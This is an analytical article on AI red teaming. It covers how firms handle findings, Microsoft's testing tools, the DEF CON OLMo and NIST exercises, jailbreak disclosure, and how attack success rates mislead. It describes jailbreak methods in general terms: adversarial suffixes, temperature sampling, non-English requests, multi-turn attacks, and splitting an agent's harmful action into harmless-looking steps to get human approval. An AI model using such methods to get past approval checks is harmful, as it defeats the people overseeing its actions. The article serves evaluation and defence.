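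The aim comes from conventional security, where defenders try to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain from it. This is a sensible way to think about residual risk, but the team doesn't report what an attack on Phi-3 cost before and after the cycles. The cost may also fall mostly on whoever discovers an attack. Once they publish a jailbreak, others can copy it for almost nothing, so developers need to know the cost of repeating an attack as well as discovering it.

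Raising the cost of an attack does not help the distressed user, who is not attacking the system. For accidental harm, a developer needs to know how often ordinary use causes harm and how severe that harm is.

The team's advice on system design is more cautious than its discussion of cycles. Like NIST, it wants developers to assume that a model given untrusted text may produce any output, including any private information in its input. The team nevertheless hopes that better design will largely contain prompt injections, as it has buffer overflows, a memory flaw that plagued software in the early 2000s. That may be optimistic, because the team attributes the problem with untrusted text to fundamental limitations of language models.

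### What happens to findings inside firms

A break-fix cycle works only if someone fixes the problems that testers find. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) asked 17 people in China what happens at that stage. All of them did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Ten were at technology companies, five were university researchers, and two had links to both universities and government. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers recruited participants through professional and social networks and asked them to suggest others. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions, and the other 15 lasted 46 minutes on average. They labelled passages in the transcripts and grouped the labels into themes.

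One theme was that red teaming tends to be "the last pass". Eleven participants placed it after developers had built the software, and four placed it just before release. By then a serious finding threatens the launch date, and managers may not want to hear it. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise his boss hinted that the defenders should win to avoid trouble later. Another tester's team broke into a weather prediction system and paused its sensors. The people in charge were furious and ordered the attacks to stop, although, by the tester's account, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw.

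The testers rarely had much power to object. In one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

Some firms tested only what a regulator might check. At a social media company, four people split a list of keywords and looked for nothing else. An expert invited to test a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms to check whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such a test can show that a filter blocks the listed words, but it provides very little evidence about other harms. An engineer at an e-commerce company openly said that her firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant on AI safety, because regulators would go after the worst offender and being the safest would spoil the customer's experience.

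The study also contains a direct example of novelty as a bad incentive. One manager told testers to use their imaginations and avoid any attack already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. That assumption is unsafe, because the organisation in CISA's case had left a published flaw unfixed despite warnings from its own staff. Ren and colleagues suggest that lists of known attacks can make this incentive worse. Defenders who see the list in advance prepare for everything on it, so testers get more credit for inventing an attack than for checking old weaknesses thoroughly.

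In a more encouraging account, a company developing an AI for psychological therapy arranged for a human counsellor to follow up when a tester showed signs of serious distress. Its staff evidently understood that changing the model would not be enough.

Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common any of this is. The participants were mostly young and inexperienced, some were recruited through personal referrals, and the researchers had only the participants' accounts of what managers did and why. The evidence about novelty comes largely from one participant. The emphasis on banned words may also reflect Chinese regulation more than AI companies in general. But the participants describe ways in which a good finding can have no effect, and an outside reader of a red-team report could not tell that this had happened.

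### Microsoft's practice since the paper

Microsoft's experience suggests that late testing is a problem outside China too. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) traces the company's most expensive safety failures to design mistakes that nobody questioned early enough, such as giving an AI system access to a tool without working through what could go wrong. By the time a red team finds the problem, the product is largely complete and the developers have to redesign it. Microsoft also admits that the lessons of red teaming tend to stay in the report on each product, even though an attack on one system often works on another with small changes.

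The two tools, Clarity and RAMPART, are meant to help with this. Both come from Microsoft's AI red team, and Microsoft used them internally before releasing them, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*. Clarity gives developers questions about their design before they write any code. RAMPART lets engineers turn a red team's finding into an automatic test that runs every time someone changes the software. The engineers write and run these tests themselves and treat a failure like any other bug. They can also test a fix against variants of the original attack, a kind of retest missing from the case studies in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*.

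A test covers only the attacks its author thought to include, so Microsoft's claim that a finding turned into a test is "permanently covered" is too strong. Because language models do not behave the same way every time, RAMPART can repeat a test and accept a system that acts safely in a set share of runs, which is at least 80 per cent in Microsoft's example. If a system only just passed and each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. That threshold might be acceptable if a successful attack caused only a minor annoyance, but hardly if it exposed private files to theft.

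Microsoft's red team carried out 67 operations in 2024, as the news site DIGIT reported, and more than 100 in 2025. Microsoft conducted nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features in the year to June 2026, so the central red team can examine only a small part of what the company releases. Microsoft has also published severity levels for common AI flaws and brought in outside testers, including ten firms with general expertise in AI risk. It is now building a network with 18 universities because, as its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* acknowledges, no single internal team has the knowledge of subjects, languages and regions needed to find many of the most serious failures.

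Recent findings mostly concern AI agents, systems that use tools to act on someone's behalf. In Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025), the red team classified the ways agents can fail, partly from its own tests. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) added seven categories. Testers got past human approval more consistently than any other control, either by wearing people down with requests or by splitting a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. In several operations, the attack needed no human action after the user started the agent.

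Microsoft gives specific remedies for these failures. The system should break a combined action into its parts before asking for approval. It should base its description of the action on what the software is about to do, because an agent under an attacker's influence may describe it misleadingly. Approval should be stricter for actions that are hard to undo. An engineer could apply this advice to the email assistant's approval rule without knowing how any of the attacks worked.

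Microsoft describes the new classification as a tool for thinking about threats and "not a compliance checklist", but it also tells red teams to make all seven new categories mandatory. A hurried firm could easily turn the categories into the kind of list that the Chinese testers described. Microsoft adds that a year of operations confirmed some of its earlier predictions and falsified others, but does not identify which ones in its announcement. It reports frequencies only in words such as "high" and "very high", so readers still cannot tell how often human approval failed.

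## Two public exercises of 2024, at DEF CON and at NIST

A company that tests its own product can also decide who sees the results. In 2024, outsiders did much of the testing in two exercises in the United States. In August, visitors to the DEF CON hacking conference tried to show that a language model did not behave as its documentation described, and its developer helped publish the lessons. In October, a smaller group in the NIST exercise reportedly found 139 new ways around the safeguards of several AI products, but NIST did not publish the group's report.

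### What counted as a flaw in OLMo

The August exercise took place at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 people attacked OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024), several of whom worked for Ai2, describe the exercise mainly from the developer's side in *To Err is AI*.

Participants had to find a *flaw*, which the organisers defined as unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope of the model's design. This is broader than a security vulnerability because it doesn't require an attacker. McGregor and colleagues give two real examples in which lawyers filed court briefs citing cases that a language model had invented. Nobody had attacked the model, but the lawyers, their clients and the courts all suffered.

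Whether behaviour counts as unexpected depends on what the developer has promised. Benchmark scores don't show this, so the organisers used a new model card that listed OLMo's intended uses alongside its scores. They deliberately made its claims too ambitious, writing that OLMo would support all common uses of a language model, while WildGuard, a separate model that screens requests and replies, would stop harmful ones. According to Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, Sven Cattell, who leads DEF CON's AI Village and co-wrote the paper, has said that public red teaming of a model "is not possible" because documentation of what models should do is so fragmented. He seems to overstate the problem, since the exercise went ahead once the organisers had a suitable model card.

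Each report contained a set of prompts, the model's replies and a written argument that the replies contradicted the model card. A panel from Ai2 and its safety partner, the UL Research Institutes, then assessed whether the problem was important, supported by the evidence and in conflict with the documentation. The software logged every prompt and reply, so participants could not show the panel only the failures. Even so, spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data.

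Participants submitted 200 reports. The panel made quick checks first and sent most reports back at that stage because the flaws were insignificant. The panel most often objected that a report merely gave another example of a known kind of failure.

### Why one striking output was weak evidence

The panel wanted evidence of systematic failure, which meant many related prompts and a record of how often they worked, because a screenshot of one failure doesn't show how often a model fails. If a model breaks its rules once in every thousand replies, a tester who collects a thousand replies has about a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A screenshot of that failure would look the same as one from a model that breaks its rules in 400 replies out of a thousand. The developer needs to know which model it has, because it may already have accepted a failure rate of one in a thousand.

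The panel settled on what to pay for by trial and error. During the first day, it introduced two bounties: $50 for an interesting result from a single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. Participants soon found that they could mass-produce single jailbreaks for $50 each. At the end of the day, the panel stopped paying the smaller bounty for jailbreaks.

This frustrated one participant, a security engineer who relied heavily on them. After several discussions with the panel, he produced more systematic evidence and won two $500 bounties and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. He earned $2,350 in all, nearly a third of the $7,400 the organisers paid out. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments. They recommend that developers reward proofs of concept, but with limits, and design the process around systematic failures. This account covers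 only one participant and comes from the people who judged him. The flood of jailbreaks is stronger evidence, because it shows how quickly testers respond to a price per exploit.

A single output is sometimes enough to show a serious problem, as when a chatbot gives somebody usable instructions for a weapon, even if the next 999 replies are harmless. But the panel's higher standard was more useful for finding out what Ai2 needed to repair.

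### What Ai2 changed

The immediate remedy for an accepted flaw was to change the model card. For example, a policy researcher showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong or invented. The card seemed to support this use, but another Ai2 document, which participants had not seen, ruled it out. The panel added the exclusion to the card.

McGregor and colleagues say this makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the lawyers' mistake. They offer no evidence for this, and a busy lawyer may never read a model card. The new wording did not stop OLMo from giving legal advice. McGregor and colleagues also discuss a stricter approach, in which the developer lists the permitted uses and treats all others as unsupported. The developer then doesn't have to wait for someone to discover each unsafe use, but this approach also relies on people reading the list.

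While processing reports, the panel discovered that the organisers had connected WildGuard to OLMo more permissively than expected. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system sent the request to OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of returning a fixed refusal, so OLMo could still comply. Many of the flaw reports reflected this arrangement, directly or indirectly. Changing the software that joined the two models might therefore have blocked many different jailbreaks at once, but participants could not have recommended this because they could not see how the system worked.

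The exercise also revealed jailbreaks that Ai2 had not accounted for, and McGregor and colleagues expect the next versions of both models to benefit. They report no retest, however, and the participants' success rate against a properly connected WildGuard remains unknown.

### Staff and report forms

McGregor and colleagues compare each decision on a report to a small peer review. The adjudicators included researchers in language models, AI safety, computer security and law. Volunteers took the participants' side and helped them improve their reports. The staff also ran what amounted to a help desk, and the authors believe the event would have failed without it.

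The panel needed specialist knowledge to judge some reports, for example to determine whether a chemical formula described a dangerous or illegal substance. Other decisions depended on the user's purpose or on what different cultures consider offensive. The paper suggests that a developer who cannot judge reports about a particular use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. That rule is demanding for a general-purpose chatbot, because people ask it about almost everything.

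The organisers had only three months to prepare, and they adapted four separate pieces of software. Participants received little guidance at first and often did not know what an acceptable report looked like. The authors' suggestions include:

- a report template, with better instructions tested on users beforehand
- a place for testers to label each output, for example as safe or unsafe
- public examples of successful reports, and perhaps unsuccessful ones
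- a reputation system, so that reviewers can filter out people who repeatedly submit bad reports
- tools for running many prompts automatically.

They consider the labels the most powerful possible addition to the software. Without them, testers had to describe their judgements in free text, which made it hard to check how many outputs supported the argument. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) similarly separates reports based on one or a few samples from those with a measured rate, and has a further category for rates that pass a critical threshold or a statistical test.

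### The exercise in Arlington

The October exercise grew out of a larger virtual pilot that NIST's programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) ran in September and October 2024. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot from the organisers' side. Any adult living in the United States could join, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a television guide reveal spoilers, a meal planner give harmful advice and a travel adviser state false information. These failures were safe substitutes for more serious ones. A spoiler, for example, stood in for private or dangerous information.

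The organisers then recruited a red team from the 30 highest scorers for an event at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security, in Arlington, Virginia. Four owners of AI models or applications had volunteered their products. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays reporting by WIRED, lists the targets as Meta's Llama model, the AI platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator and a Robust Intelligence security system. It gives the number of researchers as around 40.

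The testers tried to make the products misbehave in six categories of risk, and they assessed whether NIST's own catalogue of generative AI risks, AI 600-1, was useful for this kind of work. Not all of them had a technical background. One participant, who has a doctorate in the humanities, wrote in the blog post *Red Teaming 2* that ordinary language was often enough to get around the safeguards.

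Accounts of NIST's role differ. The Decoder describes the event as part of ARIA, while Kennedy and colleagues treat it as separate from the ARIA pilot and credit it to Humane Intelligence, a non-profit organisation, and "an undisclosed U.S. government partner". They call the results "scientifically significant" but do not report them. The figure of 139 new methods comes from the press, as does the report that testers found some categories in AI 600-1 too vague to use.

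### What a count of 139 attacks tells a developer

The 139 attacks show that a small group could find many weaknesses in two days, which should concern anyone who thought these products were secure. The total doesn't show how the attacks were distributed among the four products, and one product may have accounted for most of them.

The count also depends on what counts as a separate attack. The Decoder reports that Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when testers asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. An evaluator could count this as four attacks or one. An engineer would suspect a common cause, perhaps safety training mostly on English examples. If so, one fix could cover all four languages and others that nobody tried. Under DEF CON's second-day rules, a tester would have needed to show such a pattern to earn anything for a jailbreak.

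A total number of findings also doesn't indicate how much remains undiscovered. The organisers divided the testers into two teams. If both teams attacked the same products independently, the organisers could have used the overlap in findings to estimate roughly how much both had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by multiplying the sizes of two catches and dividing by the number of animals that appear in both.

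Suppose one team had found 100 attacks and the other 99, with 60 in common. Together they would have found 139 different attacks out of an estimated 165, leaving about 26 undiscovered. If they had found 80 and 79, with only 20 in common, they would again have found 139, but out of an estimated 316, leaving about 177. The method usually underestimates the total when some attacks are easier to find than others, but a developer would still learn more from the overlap than from the number of different attacks found.

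The ARIA pilot collected better information than a bare count. NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* told testers to note the conditions under which an application failed and to look for patterns. The pilot's measures included the success rate, the number of conversational turns an attack took, and the number and types of vulnerabilities. NIST also used a questionnaire to ask testers how many attacks they had tried and how much effort the attacks took. The Arlington report may contain similar details, but only the total is public.

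Even deciding what counts as a success is difficult. NIST did publish a report on the pilot, Amironesei, Godil and colleagues' (2025) *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, which covers seven applications from five organisations. Its appendix records how assessors judged conversations, including some with ordinary users. In one set of 964 answers about whether an application had violated its rules, assessors answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times (NIST, 2025). In the other 223, their reply to an earlier question left this one undecided. The rules concerned matters such as television spoilers. Assessors would probably find it at least as hard to decide whether a chatbot had encouraged an unhealthy emotional bond, one of the risks in the Arlington exercise.

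### The unpublished report

In the blog post *unofficial publication* (2025), a participant confirms that the testers wrote a report on the vulnerabilities and the exploits they had used, and that it was never published. The participant hints at a political reason, noting that this was January 2025, the month Donald Trump returned to office.

The Decoder reports that several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials withheld the report to avoid conflict with the incoming administration. One anonymous participant suspected resistance to topics connected with diversity, equity and inclusion. Another theory was that the government had shifted its attention to AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction. The change of administration may not be the whole explanation, because a former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden.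 NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment. None of these explanations is confirmed, and all come from unnamed sources or people outside the decision.

The owners of the four products may have lost little, since company representatives attended the event and could have learned of the attacks there, but others lost more. Anyone can build on Llama, and firms that had done so would have wanted to know that its safeguards were weaker in some languages. Rival developers could have checked their own models for the same problem. The testers' assessment of AI 600-1 would have interested organisations that use the catalogue, and it could have been published without any working exploits.

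Outsiders cannot tell what the owners fixed, either. The volunteers' work also raises a question from *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), a study of three public exercises based partly on 26 interviews: "Is the public an object being secured, or a resource being used?" The second description seems accurate when volunteers find 139 problems and the public never sees the results.

The government has since withheld other work. In June 2026, White House officials told NIST's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they implemented an executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre was still not publishing its research that November, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

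### Coordinated disclosure

Conventional security uses *coordinated disclosure* as a compromise between keeping a weakness secret and publishing it at once. The person who finds a weakness reports it privately to the supplier, who has a limited time to fix it, typically a few months, before the finder can publish. If several suppliers have the same weakness, a coordinator can inform them all, as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done since 1988. *FLARE-AI* (2026) cites research from other industries showing that disclosure by outsiders has improved security and greatly accelerated the release of patches.

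Shayne Longpre, who co-wrote the OLMo paper, and colleagues proposed a similar system for AI in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Stanford CRFM, 2025). They want a standard report form that draws on software security, with some fields completed automatically. If a flaw concerns a model's outputs, the report should state how often the undesirable outputs appear for relevant prompts. This is close to what the DEF CON panel came to require.

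Majumdar and colleagues support a coordination centre that tags each report by subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about a particular version of Llama, for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. They also want a safe harbour to protect people who test in good faith.

Part of this system now exists. In July 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced FLARE-AI, a free tool that can send one report to everyone who needs it. Its designers studied 12 existing reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. At its release, it delivered reports to only a few organisations. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, the tool can send reports to CERT/CC, whose experts can contact the affected developers and give the weakness an identifier in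 the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that people who find jailbreaks still have few good ways to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting vulnerabilities. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak, one that works on most harmful requests. He included redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

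OpenAI and Anthropic pay bounties for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the companies grade each report by criteria the participants cannot see. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. Anthropic also has a more open programme for cyber jailbreaks of one model, Claude Fable 5. This programme pays no bounties, but it lets researchers publish at an agreed time and warn other developers.

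Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to accept reports all year, publish their grading criteria, allow appeals to an independent expert and share information about jailbreaks with one another. Eventually, they would like an independent clearinghouse to receive reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and set a deadline for publication. The DEF CON panel had a similar conflict of interest because it judged flaws in its own organisation's model, but it worked in public and volunteers argued the participants' case.

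Both authors find jailbreaks themselves, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so they have an interest in a system that pays for and credits such work. But their account of specific programmes is detailed enough for the companies to dispute. They want the clearinghouse to publish the frequency of jailbreaks for each model. This has the same weakness as the count from Arlington, because a developer that welcomed reports and paid well for them would probably receive more than one that ignored them. They also want it to publish how long each developer took to fix a jailbreak, which would be a fairer comparison.

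### Whether publication helps attackers

McGregor and colleagues acknowledge an obvious objection to publishing jailbreaks, which is that disclosure may guide attackers to a flaw before the developer has dealt with it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that nobody should post a powerful jailbreak on social media while it still works. They would let developers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential, and would allow researchers to describe their work, in general terms only, once the flaw is fixed or an agreed period has passed.

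They also argue that secrecy is dangerous. A researcher with no acceptable way to report a jailbreak may publish it in frustration or sell it. A researcher who has signed a non-disclosure agreement with one developer may not be free to warn another whose model has the same weakness. Attackers can also find jailbreaks without researchers' help, particularly if simple public techniques are enough.

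This is a good answer for flaws that a developer can fix quickly, but people disagree about how many of those there are. Google says that problems with model content require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples. But a fix may stop the reported version and leave close variants working, so a general description could still help an attacker. Retesting with variants before publication would reduce this risk.

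Open models such as OLMo and Llama are harder to deal with because their developers cannot update copies that people have already downloaded. Waiting for every copy to be fixed would mean never publishing. An early warning about these models is most useful to firms that have built products on them, since these firms can add a filter or restrict what the product does without waiting for a new model.

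## Attack success rates in a disputed comparison of two jailbreaks

The DEF CON panel wanted to know how often a flaw appeared. Many AI red teams now measure this with an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met. A goal is something the system should refuse to do, such as explaining how to build a phishing website. The judge is the person or program that decides whether a reply achieves the goal.

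The name "attack success rate" is misleading because the rate usually counts goals, not attacks, as Chouldechova and colleagues point out. If a tester sends the same forbidden request 50 times and gets an answer once, the success rate for that request is 2 per cent when every attempt counts separately and 100 per cent when one answer is enough.

Chouldechova and colleagues, who all work for Microsoft, argue that researchers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. Their main example is a comparison of two jailbreaks on Llama 2, a family of open models that Meta released in 2023. These models are long out of date, so the figures are useful only as a lesson in method.

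### One reply against 392

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues introduced one of the jailbreaks, Generation Exploitation, in 2023. It changes the settings that control how a model chooses its words, such as temperature. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Raising the temperature makes it pick unlikely words more often, so the same request can produce many different replies. The other jailbreak, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a string of characters to the request, and a program adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model comply.

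On Llama 2 13B Chat, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for GCG, and concluded that theirs was more effective. But their test gave Generation Exploitation 392 chances to succeed with each request and GCG only one. For GCG, they took the final string for each request and generated a single reply. For Generation Exploitation, they generated eight replies at each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge to rule on.

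Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. Recruiting more patients would not help, because the two figures would still measure different things. A fairer test would also have given GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate strings it produced. Generation Exploitation may still be the better method, but the two published rates don't show that it is.

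### Why repetition raises the rate

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if they are independent. Suppose each reply to a request has a probability p of being harmful. The probability that one reply is harmless is 1 − p, and the probability that K replies are all harmless is (1 − p)^K. The probability of at least one harmful reply is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 0.01 and K is 392, this comes to about 0.98, so a request that works once in a hundred tries looks almost certain to succeed.

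To find out how much the settings mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same 100 requests, generating 49 replies to each request at each setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single reply stayed at about 0.2 at all but the highest temperatures, while the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature. Many requests succeeded less often at higher temperatures, and others that had almost never succeeded began to do so occasionally, which was enough to produce at least one success in 49 tries.

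An invented example shows how large this effect can be. In one system, 20 requests out of 100 always work and the other 80 never do. In a second system, each request works one time in five. Both have a single-reply success rate of 0.2. After 49 tries at each request, the share that has worked at least once is still 0.2 in the first system but almost 1 in the second.

This also means that putting an average rate into the formula won't reliably predict the result of more attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Strong prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred. From the single-attempt rate, the formula would predict about 38 per cent with ten attempts and 99 per cent with a hundred.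 We would expect this shortfall if some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Testers therefore need to measure the rate at several numbers of attempts instead of extrapolating from one.

### Asking the same question 50 times

Another study, by Junjie Chu and colleagues, compared 17 jailbreaks on eight models. A jailbreak typically had about 50 chances to succeed with each request. As a baseline, the researchers sent each request without a jailbreak, but only once.

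Chouldechova and colleagues gave the baseline the same advantage. They sent the study's 160 published requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat and generated 50 replies to each at a temperature of 2.0. The judge counted at least one reply as a success for 0.83 of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but some elaborate jailbreaks may achieve little more than asking the same question 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers who count any success in many attempts to show that a new jailbreak does better than repeating the unaltered request.

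Novel exploits are a poor basis for rating an assessment. An attack can be original and have a high success rate, while the developer learns only that the model sometimes complies if someone keeps asking.

Counting any success in many attempts is reasonable, since real attackers can try again. The right number of attempts depends on the threat model, the description of who the attacker is and what they can do. Someone who wants an abusive message can generate hundreds and recognise a good one, but an attacker seeking instructions for a dangerous chemical may not know which of 392 replies is correct. An outsider who sends malicious emails to a firm's assistant may have only a few tries before an employee notices. FAR.AI instead ranks models by how much a jailbreak costs.

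### When the judge is wrong

Even with the same number of attempts, two rates may differ only because the judge makes different mistakes. Let α be the true share of harmful replies. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful replies that it correctly flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. When the judge rules on one reply per request, the expected result is:

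E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe systems. Half the replies of each are harmful, so α is 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 per cent of the replies from each. Yet one system scores 0.46 on average and the other 0.60. For 100 replies from each system, these figures imply the following counts:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
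| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 8 | 15 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported success rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge flags system B's responses more readily, perhaps because of their style. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Andriushchenko and colleagues tried one jailbreak on two Claude models and judged the replies in two ways. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24 per cent for Claude Haiku and 40 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 per cent for Haiku and 36 per cent for Sonnet, so the choice of judge reversed the ranking of the two models.

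False positives matter most when a system is hard to attack. Suppose only 1 per cent of replies are harmful, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 5 per cent of harmless ones. The expected measured rate is 5.85 per cent, nearly six times the true figure. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a hundred, and its errors are independent, a model that never produces anything harmful will still be counted as jailbroken on about 98 per cent of requests after 392 replies to each. Some of the successes behind the 0.83 could be false positives, particularly as high temperatures can produce garbled text. Huang and colleagues found that their own judge flagged replies containing only placeholder symbols, which they had to filter out.

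The industry consortium MLCommons reduces this problem by measuring a change instead of a single rate. Its draft benchmark, described in *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), tests a system with ordinary hazardous requests and again with jailbreaks added, using the same judge both times. It reports the drop in the share of safe replies. If the judge's error rates stay the same, the expected measured drop equals the true drop multiplied by TPR − FPR, because the false positives common to both tests cancel out. This is especially useful here because the original benchmark's developers set the judge's thresholds to avoid passing harmful replies as safe, which probably makes it flag more harmless ones.

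Jailbreaks may affect the judge, and if they do, the false positives do not cancel. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that strings of nonsense characters can make a model ramble in ways that judges mistake for compliance. They recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each jailbreak when either could affect it.

### Test requests that are not harmful

A judge can also correctly report that a model complied with a request when there was nothing wrong with complying. The 160 requests from Chu and colleagues were supposed to violate major AI companies' usage policies, but some asked for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge subscribers. Success rates in certain categories reached 0.8 to 0.94 without any jailbreak.

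Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They found one clear violation, seven borderline requests and two harmless ones. Many asked whether a model *could* do something forbidden, without telling it to. In the sample replies that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the only request that clearly broke the policy. Yet the political activities category had the highest attack success rate on two OpenAI models, which Chu and colleagues presented as a failure to enforce the company's rules.

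If a fifth of the requests in a test are harmless and a model answers them all, the attack success rate will be at least 20 per cent even if the model refuses every harmful request. A model that won't discuss dating apps will look safer than one that discusses them. The 0.83 from repeated sampling has the same problem because it came from the same 160 requests. It is still useful for comparison with other jailbreaks tested on those requests, but it is a poor measure of danger.

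Comparing one category with another is risky even when every request is harmful. A model may score worse on hate speech than on adult content because the test's requests are cruder for one than for the other. Chouldechova and colleagues note that researchers have no principled way to match the difficulty of requests across subjects and often don't try.

### When no attack succeeds

A success rate of zero also needs interpretation. The earlier figure of 1 per cent for three hundred failed attempts comes from the same reasoning as the formula for repeated attempts. If each attack has a probability p of success, the probability that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)^n. We want the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with this result. At 95 per cent confidence, that is the value for which the result would occur only 5 per cent of the time:

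(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After a hundred failures and no successes, the success rate could still be as high as 3 per cent. After three thousand, it could be as high as 0.1 per cent. The approximation gives too high a limit for very small tests. After five failures it gives 60 per cent, while the exact equation gives 45 per cent.

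The bound holds only if the judge detects every successful attack. If it detects only 76 per cent of them, as with system A in the example, 300 apparent failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.3 per cent.

It also assumes that the trials are independent draws from the attacks that matter, which is much harder to satisfy. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak may all fail for the same reason, in which case they amount to little more than a single trial. The attacks may also be too weak for the system under test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing centre, helped to analyse a red-teaming competition and reported that attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way round. A strong model could therefore resist thousands of attacks developed against weak models,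 and its developer would still have little idea how it would fare against attacks designed for it.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

In a conversation, an attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the request, adopt a persona or approach the subject gradually. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models for Cisco, the networking and security company, with and without this opportunity. Each model received 2,006 single-turn prompts, which allow one message and one reply. In the multi-turn tests, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Some of the results, from models available in May 2026, were:

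| Model | Single-turn rate | Multi-turn rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

A customer who chose a model by its single-turn rate could be misled. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 look almost equally resistant to single prompts, but GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often in multi-turn conversations.

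The size of the gap between the two rates is harder to interpret. Nova 2 Lite had the second-worst result of the Amazon models on single prompts, but the best of all 15 models in conversation. An attacker with several turns can always begin with a prompt that works on its own. If both tests had used the same goals and prompts, and one success anywhere in a conversation had been enough, extra turns could not have reduced the attacker's chances. Conley and Chang treat Nova 2 Lite as weak against single prompts but strong in conversation. They may be right, but the difference could also come from the choice of attacks or how Cisco counted them.

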